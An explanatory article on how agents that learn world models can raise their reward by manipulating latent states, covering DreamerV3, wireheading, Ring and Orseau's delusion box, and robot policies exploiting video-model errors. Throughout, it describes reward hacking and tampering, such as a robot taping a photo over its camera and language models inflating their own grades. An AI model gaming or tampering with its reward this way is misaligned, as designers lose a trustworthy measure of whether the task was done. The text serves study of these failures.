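# Reward manipulation through the latent state of a learned world model

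## How an agent learns a world model and a policy together

Reward manipulation through the latent state is a possible failure of artificial agents that learn a model of the world while they learn how to act. Such an agent stores its estimate of the current situation as a vector of numbers, the latent state, which no sensor measures directly. Its score is calculated from this vector. The agent can raise the score by doing its task better, but it may also be able to raise it by moving the vector to high-scoring values without doing the task. Researchers study this problem under the names reward tampering (improperly influencing the process that computes the reward), wireheading (raising the reward signal directly instead of doing the work it stands for) and model exploitation (a policy doing better in the learned model than in reality because the model is wrong).

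### Reward, policy and return

These agents belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards to come:

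G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps their sum finite. With the common choice of γ = 0.997, a reward about 230 steps in the future counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to about 333.

### A robot that cannot see the whole room

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional office-cleaning robot. In one example, if the robot is rewarded for an office free of messes, it might disable its vision so that it doesn't find any, or cover them with something opaque. Suppose a smaller version of this robot has one room to clean and one camera. The designer wants a clean room, so a program checks each camera image and gives a reward of 1 if the image shows no mess and 0 otherwise.

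The robot cannot tell from its camera whether the room is clean, because there may be dirt under the table. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent's observations give incomplete information about the state. The robot can only estimate the probability b that the room is clean and update it as it works.

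Suppose that b starts at 0.5, that one pass of the vacuum turns a dirty room clean 70 per cent of the time, and that a clean room stays clean. Suppose also that the image shows no mess in 90 per cent of looks at a clean room (shadows cause the odd false alarm) and in 20 per cent of looks at a dirty one. After one pass, and before the robot looks, b rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Then the camera returns an image without a mess, and Bayes' rule gives

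P(clean | no mess visible) = (0.85 × 0.9) / (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2) ≈ 0.96.

An image showing a mess would have lowered b to 0.41. A second image without a mess would raise b from 0.96 to 0.99 if it were an independent test. If the table hides the same dirt in both images, the tests are not independent, and the calculation leaves the robot more confident than it should be.

Each new value of b depends only on the old value, the action and the latest observation, so the robot can forget everything else. A summary of past observations and actions that is sufficient for predicting the future is called a belief state. A policy that uses the belief state can do as well as one that uses the whole history. The expected reward is also a function of the belief. If the reward is 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one, then the expected reward at b = 0.96 is 0.96. Some actions are useful only because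 they improve the belief. For example, an optimal policy may include driving round the table to look beneath it, even though this cleans nothing.

### From belief to latent state

The calculation above needed a list of states and a table of probabilities. A camera image provides neither, so agents that work from images learn neural networks to replace them. The best-known family of such agents is Dreamer. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe its third generation, DreamerV3, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 handled over 150 tasks with one fixed configuration and was, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as the representative agent of its type.

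The world model of DreamerV3 consists of these learned functions, where x is the observation, a the action and t the time step:

- a sequence model, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which carries memory forward;
- an encoder, which draws a vector zₜ from a distribution q(z | hₜ, xₜ) and so brings in the new image;
- a dynamics predictor, which draws a guess at zₜ from p(z | hₜ), without the image;
- a reward predictor, a predictor of whether the episode continues, and a decoder that reconstructs the image, all of which read hₜ and zₜ.

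The pair sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ) is the latent state. In the robot example, hₜ corresponds to the belief of 0.85 before the robot looked, and zₜ adds the information from the image, like the update to 0.96. Unlike the 0.96, which Bayes' rule defines as a probability, the entries of zₜ have no fixed meaning. Training keeps whatever entries help predict images, rewards and episode endings. The latent state can therefore serve as a belief state, but nothing guarantees that it is accurate.

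An agent can learn the equivalent of a world model without having a separate module for it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that a sufficiently general agent's policy already contains a world model, which they define as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability P that an action in one state leads to a given next state. Their proof infers these probabilities from the agent's choices between incompatible sub-goals. If the agent fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent, on all goals built from up to n sub-goals, the error is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.11. The theorem assumes a fully observed environment, which the cleaning robot does not have. It also recovers only transition probabilities, so it leaves open whether an agent without an explicit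 model also has something like a reward predictor.

### One training cycle

DreamerV3 trains three networks at the same time: a world model (parameters φ), a critic (parameters ψ) that estimates the expected return from a latent state, and an actor (parameters θ), which is the policy.

The cycle begins in the real environment, where the actor picks actions without looking ahead and the agent stores observations, actions, rewards and episode endings in a replay buffer. The agent then draws sequences from the buffer and runs the encoder and the sequence model over them to compute a latent state for each step.

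The world model learns from these recorded sequences through three losses. The prediction loss is large when the latent state poorly predicts the recorded image, reward or ending. The dynamics loss measures the distance between the dynamics predictor's estimate of zₜ and the vector the encoder produces from the image, and it trains the predictor to reduce that distance. The representation loss measures the same distance but trains the encoder to produce vectors that are easier to predict. A stop-gradient, an instruction that keeps a loss from changing a chosen part of the network, ensures that each of these two losses trains only its intended part. An encoder that gave the same vector for every image would be perfectly predictable, but its output would contain no information. DreamerV3 guards against this by giving the representation loss a tenth of the weight of the others and by switching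 off both distance losses once they fall below a small threshold.

In the second half of the cycle, the agent works without the environment, starting from latent states taken from the recorded sequences. The actor chooses an action, the sequence model and the dynamics predictor produce the next latent state, and the reward predictor predicts its reward. This repeats for 16 steps. The robot can stay in its charging dock while the computer runs thousands of these imagined passes over the carpet. The imagined steps use neither camera images nor rewards from the program that checks the images.

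Sixteen steps are few when rewards hundreds of steps away still count, so the critic covers the rest. The agent works backwards from the critic's estimate v at the end of the rollout and mixes predicted rewards with the critic's estimates along the way:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here cₜ is 1 while the episode continues and 0 when it ends, and λ sets the mixture. The critic learns to predict R. The actor learns to choose an action more often if its R exceeded the critic's estimate and less often if R fell short. The actor also receives a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

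| Loss | Data | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | recorded | decoder, reward and continuation predictors, and the encoder and sequence model that feed them |
| Dynamics | recorded | dynamics predictor and sequence model, with the encoder's output as a fixed target |
| Representation | recorded | encoder, with the dynamics predictor's output as a fixed target |
| Critic | imagined; recorded, at lower weight | critic, and to some extent the latent state |
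| Actor | imagined | actor |

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes DreamerV2 as keeping the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their gradients don't change its representations. DreamerV3 separates the critic's learning from the world model less strictly. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the gradients from reward and value prediction or those from image reconstruction, so that only the other kind could shape the latent state. The agent's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. The experiment makes sense only if value prediction also shapes the latent state in the full agent.

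The actor's loss cannot change the reward predictor, because a stop-gradient blocks gradients through the term that contains the returns. But the actor can choose actions that lead to latent states for which the reward predictor predicts a high reward, whether or not a real reward would follow. In DreamerV3, a small version of this problem appeared at the start of training, when randomly initialized networks predicted large, unfounded rewards that delayed learning. Initializing the output weights of the reward predictor and critic to zero fixed it.

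The improved actor then returns to the environment and gathers new data, and the world model trains on that data too. If the carpet was easier to clean in the model's predictions than in reality, the new data include the worse real results. Training on them corrects the model only in situations the current policy leads the agent into.

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without access to the game. First, a network that compresses video frames and a transformer that predicts the compressed frames are trained on the recordings. Next, the transformer gains small output networks for policy and reward, and learns to predict the recorded players' actions and the rewards for some twenty tasks. Finally, the policy is trained inside the model, with updates to the policy and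 value outputs while the transformer stays frozen. (Unfreezing it brings small gains, but training must then continue to include the prediction losses to preserve its function.) When tested in the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent.

Dreamer 4 limits the influence of the agent's task on the world model's predictions in two ways. First, the parts of the transformer that predict frames receive the agent's actions but have no access to its task, so a prediction cannot depend directly on the goal. Second, half of the training sequences in the later phases show a player succeeding at a task, and a model trained mostly on such sequences would overestimate the likelihood of success. The frame-prediction loss therefore uses only the other half, a uniform sample of the recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations".

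### Degrees of coupling

The world model is trained to predict and the policy to earn reward, so the model can accurately predict many details that do not matter for the task. Researchers have responded by linking the training of the two to varying degrees.

- The model can come first and stay frozen, as with Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, who trained theirs on 10,000 runs of a random policy and only then fitted a small controller to it.
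- Model and policy can learn in one loop from separate losses, as in DreamerV2.
- Value prediction can shape the latent state, as in the game-playing agent MuZero, whose hidden state, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), need neither reconstruct the observation nor match the true state of the environment.
- Encoder, model and policy can share one objective, such as the lower bound on expected return that Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022), in *Simplifying Model-Based RL*, derived for the purpose.
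- Reward alone can train the model, so that a good model is by definition one that yields a high-return policy.

"Joint training" covers every arrangement in which the model and policy learn in one loop, whether or not they share a loss. "Single-objective training" is the narrower case in which both maximise the same quantity. Roughly speaking, the more tightly the model and policy are coupled, the less the recorded observations constrain the latent state. DreamerV3 lies between training with separate losses and training in which value prediction shapes the latent state, while Dreamer 4 is close to using a frozen model. The constraint can be very weak even without a shared objective. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MuZero's latent state has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, but not of the image.

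### Imagined, observed and intended return

So far, the word "return" has referred to different quantities. The imagined return is the total reward a policy gets inside the learned model, where the reward predictor supplies every reward. A Dreamer-style actor maximises this quantity, and *Masked World Models for Visual Control* (2022) uses "return" in this sense. The observed return is the total reward that the agent's reward process gives in the real environment. The intended return is the total reward the designer would assign if they knew everything that had happened.

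Suppose the cleaning robot faces a wine stain, and each return is the undiscounted sum of rewards over ten steps. If the world model wrongly predicts that one pass of the vacuum removes the stain, the imagined return of vacuuming is 10, but the observed and intended returns are both 0 because the stain stays visible in the camera images. If the robot instead pulls a rug over the stain, and the world model correctly predicts that the images will show no mess, the imagined and observed returns are both 10, but the intended return is 0. More recordings would reveal the error about vacuuming but would confirm the prediction about the rug.

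Imagined return can also fall short of observed return. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs inside a deliberately noisy model of a video game. The controller survived an average of 918 time steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

A gap between the reward an agent optimizes and the true reward does the most harm when it changes which policy ranks highest. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. The kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined. If a simplified reward values the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, the robot cleans those two rooms instead of the kitchen.

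## What counts as manipulating a latent state

For an agent such as DreamerV3, the score is the imagined return, which depends on the latent states in each rollout. An agent manipulates its latent state when these conditions hold together:

- A change in the policy, the model, the training data or the observations alters the latent states that determine the score.
- The score rises as a result, and would fall back if accurate latent states replaced the altered ones.
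- The intended return does not rise.
- Training or planning favoured the change because of the higher score.

An accurate latent state is the one that a correct model would infer or predict from the same observations and actions.

The last condition requires optimisation pressure but no intention. Such pressure exists wherever a process compares alternatives by score and keeps the better ones, as training does with the settings of a neural network. If a hardware fault in a hot corner of the room sets the robot's estimate of cleanliness to 1, the score rises by accident. If training then makes the robot visit that corner more often because earlier visits scored well, this is manipulation, even though nothing in the policy represents the fault. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) similarly require little of an agent before attributing a goal to it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions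 in Reinforcement Learning*, they define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that competence often precedes comprehension, and leave open whether pursuing such a goal takes advanced causal reasoning.

### Four routes to a false score

Optimisation can act at several points between the room and the predicted reward.

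**Steering imagined rollouts.** The policy can lead the rollouts into states that the model gets wrong. In the wine stain example, if scrubbing removes the stain after two steps, it earns 8 out of 10 both in the model and in reality. Vacuuming still earns 10 in the model and 0 in reality, so an actor trained on imagined returns learns to vacuum. The model's parameters need not change, because the policy only has to find the error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by this kind of reversal, in which one policy scores higher than another in the learned model but lower in the real environment.

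**Changing the model's parameters.** In the earlier example, one pass of the vacuum raised the robot's belief b that the room is clean from 0.5 to 0.85. If updates that increase predicted reward can change the dynamics predictor, they can raise the predicted success rate of a pass from 70 to 95 per cent. The same pass then raises b to 0.975, although the vacuum cleans no better than before. An update to the encoder could also raise b by mapping images of dirty floors to the latent state for clean ones. DreamerV3's actor loss cannot make either change because it trains only the actor. In single-objective training, nothing prevents these changes unless the shared objective also penalises inaccurate predictions.

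Whether a robot's choice of training data counts as manipulation depends on the reason for the choice. Suppose that vacuuming works 95 per cent of the time on open floor and 45 per cent of the time under the table. A robot that never goes under the table records only the easy passes, so its model, though trained only for accuracy, predicts 95 per cent everywhere. If the robot stays away because it does not fit, its data are biased, but the imagined return did not cause the bias. If a developer trains twenty robots and keeps the one with the highest imagined return, the selection favours robots that avoid data that would lower their models' predictions. DreamerV3's actor, by contrast, gets no direct credit for the effect of its data on later versions of the model.

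**Altering the observations.** The robot can tape a photograph of clean carpet over its lens. Under the probabilities used earlier, each image without a mess multiplies the odds of a clean room by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so three of them raise b from 0.5 to 0.99. This works only while the model treats the photograph as an ordinary view of the room. A model that has learned about the tape assigns the same probability to the image whether the floor is clean or dirty, so b stays at 0.5. But the program that checks the images still gives a reward of 1, and a reward predictor trained on those rewards will correctly predict it.

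### External rewards and rewards defined on the latent state

Whether one of these agents counts as manipulating a latent state usually depends on where its reward comes from. DreamerV3 trains its reward predictor on rewards from the environment, so new data can correct a wrong prediction if the policy visits the situation and the predictor keeps learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes an Atari experiment in which a new agent was trained with a frozen reward model that had been learned from human feedback. The agent's return according to the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. Collecting feedback during the agent's training would have given the user a chance to correct the loopholes in the reward model.

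New data cannot show that the external reward is wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that weighs several world models by how well they fit its experience. In one model, the reward is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard. In a more benign one, it depends on satisfying the operators. As long as the operators enter honest ratings, the two models can agree on every reward the agent has received. To find out which is right, the agent would have to try wireheading.

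Now suppose that the designer defines the reward as a function of the latent state, such as the value of one entry that seems to track cleanliness. There is no recorded reward to compare it with. Training could double that entry in the encoder's output and halve the weight that every predictor gives it. The predicted images would be exactly the same, but the reward would be twice as large. If the reward instead came from a predictor fitted to external rewards, doubling the entry would make its predictions too high, and its loss would push its weight on that entry down. Observations can therefore still reveal errors in the images predicted from the latent state, but not in the reward that the designer's function assigns to it.

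Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a simple version of this situation, in which language models grade their own answers. A grade is an output, not a latent state, but here too nothing outside the model checks the reward. They first showed that if a manipulative action always yields the maximum reward of 1, and honest work yields at most r < 1 per step, then starting with manipulation gives a return at least 1 − r higher than starting with honest work, whatever the discount factor. They then trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters on three tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B was rewarded according to its own grades for one-sentence news summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, both were around 0.20.

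To separate the effect of the incentive from ordinary overconfidence, another condition had the models grade themselves but based the reward on the correct answers. Grades on the summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 in this condition and by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so more than half of the inflation would have occurred without the incentive. In arithmetic, Mistral-7B inflated its grades and still got 75 per cent of the answers right. A model can therefore learn the task and manipulate its score at the same time, so the definition has to apply to each change separately.

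### The delusion box and the self-delusion function

The oldest of the terms is wireheading. It comes from neuroscience, where it means direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre, according to Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. In experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, rats neglected food to press a button that activated an electrode in their own brains. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about machines. According to a LessWrong wiki entry, he argued that AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns and plans optimally but that no computer could run, would find ways to control its own reward channel.

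Ring and Orseau (2011) formalized the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by placing a "delusion box" between the environment and an agent modelled on AIXI. The box is a function d from observations to observations, and the agent writes the program for d as part of each action. At first, d leaves observations unchanged. A reinforcement-learning agent, whose reward is part of its observation, can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

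Their argument also gives a threshold for when using the box becomes the better choice. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects 0.8 per step from honest work will use the box once it is about 83 per cent sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.2 will do so at about 56 per cent.

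Ring and Orseau applied the same reasoning to agents with other aims. An agent with a goal defined on its observations uses the box to produce observations that satisfy the goal. An agent that gets utility from correct predictions uses it to make its observations predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn nothing about the outside world from its own program. Learned world models are also trained for accurate prediction, and if the policy shared that objective, the robot could satisfy it by staring at a blank wall.

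In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard called the delusion box "in a sense a formalization" of wireheading. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with a number of about 10¹⁶.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) limits the delusion box to the reward. In its model, a principal, such as a chess judge, observes the world state s and issues an inner reward ř. The agent receives r = d(ř), where the self-delusion function d is part of the state and so depends on the agent's past actions. The agent receives the true reward if d is the identity, but if it has rewired its sensor to report a win, d returns 1 for every ř. In a toy simulation with 20 states and four possible delusions, the reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which d returned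 the maximum reward.

They also showed that learning the designer's wishes from rewards does not by itself remove the problem. In their example, a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to a loss being worth −1 and 1/3 to it being worth +1. A loss therefore has an expected value of −1/3, while a neutral position is worth 0 under both hypotheses, so the agent should avoid losing. But if the agent loses and also sets its sensor to report 1, the report is consistent only with a loss being worth +1. This manufactured evidence changes the agent's belief about the goal. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the second hypothesis to 1, so the agent now values the loss at 1.

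In both models the falsification happens before the signal reaches the agent. With a learned encoder e, it can also happen inside the agent, because the predicted reward for an image x is r̂(e(d(x))), where r̂ is the reward predictor. Even if d leaves the image unchanged, an encoder that maps clean and dirty floors to the same vector can have the same effect as a delusion box. Everitt and Hutter assumed that delusion takes deliberate action by the agent and is unlikely to happen by accident. That is plausible for a robot that has to find some tape, but much less plausible for an encoder that receives reward-seeking updates, because ordinary training steps are enough to cause delusion.

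### Gaming, tampering and plain error

Writers disagree on what wireheading covers, so the word alone doesn't identify which part of the process an agent has corrupted. Amodei and colleagues use it when an agent physically replaces its objective, for example by interfering with the sensor that counts the score in a board game. Everitt and colleagues apply it to tampering with the reward program's code or output, and treat false inputs to the program as a separate problem. Africa and Ting associate it with tampering with the observation channel.

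Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward's specification, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. They note that the remedies may differ, with a better reward model for gaming and more secure software and hardware for tampering. Everitt and colleagues count input tampering as a special kind of gaming, so the categories overlap.

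Latent-state manipulation cuts across these terms. The test in the definition, replacing the actual latent states with accurate ones, shows where it applies.

| What happens | Usual name | Would accurate latent states lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot earns reward for each load of dirt, so it tips out its dustbin and vacuums again | reward gaming | no |
| The robot rewrites the reward program to pay 1 every time | reward-function tampering, wireheading | no |
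| The robot covers its lens with a photograph, and the reward depends on the image | input tampering | no |
| The robot covers its lens with a photograph, and the reward depends on b, which the model miscalculates | input tampering | yes |
| Training makes the encoder output the "clean" value for every image | reward tampering, if the reward is defined on that value | yes |
| The robot vacuums a stain that vanishes only in the model | model exploitation | yes |
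| The robot mistakes a grey sock for dirt | prediction error | no, they would raise it |

An agent can game a reward defined on its latent state even when that state is accurate. Everitt and colleagues point out that the reward function may misinterpret some of the agent's belief states, and the agent can then score highly by entering them. In that case, the error is in the reward function.

Prediction error differs from manipulation because nothing selects the error for its effect on the score. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who tries to dry his hair with a pistol he has mistaken for a hair dryer, and shoots himself. The consequences are worse than those of most wireheading, but no process favoured the mistake. Optimisation could not favour some errors at all. In a task without an end, a reward predictor that is too high by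 0.1 everywhere adds about 33 to the score of every policy at γ = 0.997, so it gives none of them an advantage.

### Hard cases

A robot changes what reaches the encoder both when it turns its camera and when it puts a photograph in front of the lens. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two by an "intended range of variation" in how observations relate to the features that matter for the task. Turning the camera stays within this range, but using the photograph does not. The distinction has to refer to the features that matter because the camera shows whatever is in front of it in both cases. The designer must still decide where the range ends, and a robot that turns to face a blank wall is a borderline case.

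The robot's belief, b, provides a more definite test. At b = 0.85, an ordinary look at the room has a 79.5 per cent chance of showing no mess, which raises b to 0.96, and a 20.5 per cent chance of showing one, which lowers it to 0.41. The probability-weighted average is still 0.85. Under an accurate model, looking can make the robot better informed but cannot raise b on average. The wall looks the same whatever the state of the floor, so looking at it should not change b. If the model ignores the camera's direction, it treats the wall as an image without a mess and raises b to 0.96. A policy that learns to face the wall for this reason is manipulating the latent state.

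A better representation can also raise the score without the robot cleaning anything more. Suppose the encoder learns to recognise shadows, so that it finds no mess in 98 per cent of images of clean rooms, up from 90 per cent. If half of all rooms are clean, the average b after one look rises from 0.75 to 0.81 in clean rooms and falls from 0.25 to 0.19 in dirty ones. Someone who tested the robot only in clean rooms would see a higher score with no change in the intended return. This is not manipulation, because accurate latent states would not bring the score back down. An encoder that outputs "clean" for every room would also raise the score in clean rooms, so only tests in dirty rooms can distinguish the two encoders.

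An error can also help by luck. If the model wrongly predicts a double reward for vacuuming under the table, the policy sends the robot there first, and the robot may remove dirt it would otherwise have missed. The imagined return is too high, and training favoured the policy because of the error, but the definition excludes this case because the intended return has also risen. If the floor under the table were clean and the dirt were elsewhere, the robot would waste time there, and the same policy would meet all the definition's conditions.

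## Policies that exploit errors in a learned model

A policy can raise its imagined return by steering rollouts into situations that the world model gets wrong, such as one where a wine stain vanishes only in the model. The classic demonstration is Ha and Schmidhuber's video-game experiment. Controllers trained in less noisy versions of their model scored higher in the model than in the game, in two cases more than ten times as high, while the controller trained in a noisier version did not.

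### A model in which monsters stopped firing

The game is a scenario from the shooter Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent moves left or right to avoid them. It earns one point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average above 750. The agent has three components:

- V, a vision network, compresses each image to 64 numbers.
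- M, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step), predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the agent is about to die.
- C, the controller, chooses a move from a weighted sum of the numbers it receives.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded an agent that moved at random, trained V and M on the recordings, and then kept both fixed. They trained C entirely inside M with an evolutionary method. In each generation, 64 versions of C played 16 rounds each, and the better ones shaped the next generation. A round ended when M's predicted probability of death rose above 50 per cent, so C's score was the number of steps for which M predicted survival.

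In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some rounds, kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements extinguished it, which is impossible in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber trace the problem partly to the information C receives. Of its 1,088 inputs, 64 come from V and the other 1,024 from M's memory, which M uses to compute the next frame. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state, instead of only the screen a human player sees. C cannot overwrite the memory directly, but its actions are inputs to M and so change what M computes next.

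When C plays the real game, it can still read M's memory, but the memory only contains a forecast, and the game determines whether a monster fires. A policy that uses the memory to time a fireball-cancelling move will therefore work only in the model. DreamerV3's actor also reads the latent state from which its world model computes the next one.

M had gaps because it learned from recordings of an agent that moved at random. Such an agent survives for about 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained little skilled dodging. Joint training played no part, because M was already fixed when C's training began.

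### Why a low temperature removed the fireballs

To make exploitation harder, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted the temperature, which controls how random M's predictions are. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
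| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

M produces five weighted bell curves for each of the 64 numbers that describe the next frame, and the simulation draws each number from its mixture of curves. The mixture can represent events that either happen or don't, such as a monster firing. In the usual implementation of temperature τ, the program raises each weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It also narrows the curves at low temperatures and widens them at high ones.

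Suppose M gives a weight of 0.9 to a monster holding its fire and 0.1 to it shooting a fireball. At τ = 1, a fireball starts in 10 per cent of draws, and at τ = 1.15 in about 13 per cent. At τ = 0.1, the odds of a fireball fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 9¹⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion, so in practice the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does.

The row for 0.10 is therefore weaker evidence of exploitation than its gap suggests. If nearly every policy survives to the limit, training on the score does not favour one that dodges. The resulting controller lasted 193 steps in the game, about the same as random movement, which lasted 210. Most of the gap comes from an error that raises the score of every policy. The extinguished fireballs are better evidence because the outcome depended on how the agent moved. Ha and Schmidhuber describe that behaviour but give no separate scores for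 it.

Raising the temperature makes a trick less reliable, because the same move can lead to different next frames, but too much noise makes the model too hard to learn in. At a temperature of 1.30, scores fell in both the model and the real game, although the game scores also varied less from round to round. Developers have to find the right temperature by testing in the real game, because the score in the model was highest at 0.10, which produced the worst controller of the five.

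### Robot policies trained in generated video

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an imperfect model almost always ranks some policies wrongly if the set of policies is large enough, but only experiments can show whether training finds those policies. Much of the recent evidence comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually train it to imitate human demonstrations, which leaves it poor at recovering from mistakes. Reinforcement learning can help, but trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can damage the robot. Several groups therefore run reinforcement learning inside a video model, which generates what the cameras would show after each movement. A separate classifier predicts from the generated video whether the robot has succeeded.

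Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, trained policies this way. Their policy sees the generated images and not the video model's internal vectors, so it lacks the access that C had to M's memory. From one starting point, the policy and the video model produce a group of imagined attempts, and the classifier gives each a reward R of 1 or 0. The update then makes the actions in an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

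A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

A false success counts as much as a real one in this formula. Suppose eight attempts all contain failed grasps, but the video model shows one succeeding. That attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5, and the other seven get about −0.35 each. Zhu and colleagues also discard any group in which all attempts have the same result, since it provides no signal for the update. If the policy can never complete a task in reality, it therefore trains only on groups that contain a false success.

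In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a policy's imagined and real success as it learned. Their real environment was LIBERO, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks in a conventional physics simulator. They trained a video model on 1,500 attempts by the initial policy and then optimised the policy inside it. Success in the video model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. After they retrained the model on 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, the two curves moved closer together. Jiang and colleagues plot the curves but do not state the size of the gap.

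They give two reasons for the gap. The video model takes its own generated frames as input, so small errors accumulate over a long rollout. Training also changes the policy's actions until they no longer resemble those in the recordings. The follow-up *WoVR+* (2026) also describes this drift.

Training improved the policy despite the gap. Across two LIBERO suites (groups of ten tasks), the initial policy succeeded in 50.0 per cent of attempts. Training in the first video model, without the later update, raised this to 75.8 per cent, and the full method reached 82.5 per cent. A policy can therefore exploit some of the model's errors and still get better at its task.

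Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, tried to reduce the reward given to unreliable generated video. They trained another network to estimate how far a clip departs from what the cameras would have recorded, as a score H between 0 and 1, and multiplied each reward by 1 − αH. Average success on three LIBERO suites rose from 48.7 to 63.7 per cent. Their reproduction of WoVR, without the model update or this discount, reached 60.9 per cent. The 2.8-point difference is consistent with false successes having impaired the reproduction's training, but it is small. Chen and colleagues also chose α separately for each suite, and the reproduction did better on one of the three.

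### Errors in the predicted outcome and in the reward

A false success can come from either of two parts of the system. The transition model may generate a successful grasp where the real one would fail, or the reward predictor may take an accurate video of a failure for a success. To separate these errors, researchers can run the same policy on the real robot and give the recordings to the same classifier. If I is the success rate in the model, K the rate that the classifier reports for the real recordings, and T the true rate, then

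I − T = (I − K) + (K − T).

With I = 90 per cent, K = 70 and T = 60, the transition model accounts for 20 points of the gap and the classifier for 10. This split is approximate, because the transition model's 20 points also include any mistakes the classifier makes only on generated video, for example when an object blurs.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured transition errors without a reward predictor. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by making the robot grip too weakly or let go too early, and executed the altered versions to see which ones failed. For each failure, they used a fixed image encoder to measure whether the video model's prediction was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. On a physical robot arm, the predictions for 13 of 15 failing sequences were closer to success in one test, and all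 15 were in another. After they fine-tuned the model on altered sequences, both failed and successful, the number fell to between 4 and 6.

They also tested a model that predicts a value for success directly. In one LIBERO suite, it gave 79 per cent of 484 verified failures a value above 0.5. That share averaged about 50 per cent over four suites. It was 2.5 per cent in one of them, but the model also gave low values to nearly all the successes in that suite, so it could not tell the two apart there either. The values do not identify which part of the system is at fault, because the model computes them from the starting situation and the planned actions. A high value for a failing sequence may mean that the model predicted the wrong outcome, or that it predicted the right outcome and valued it too highly.

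Xu and colleagues chose the altered actions themselves, so they found errors that a policy could exploit but did not show that a trained policy does exploit them. Correcting the errors had little effect on the robot's performance. The repaired model completed 96.6 per cent of LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.8 per cent for a version fine-tuned for equally long on the official data alone.

Contact between a robot and an object is a common source of transition errors. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares six models on a benchmark that checks, among other things, whether objects in the video react to the robot's actual movement or its commanded movement. The best scores were 85.7 for avoiding imaginary contact and 37.1 for reproducing pushing, pulling, rotating, shaking and dropping.

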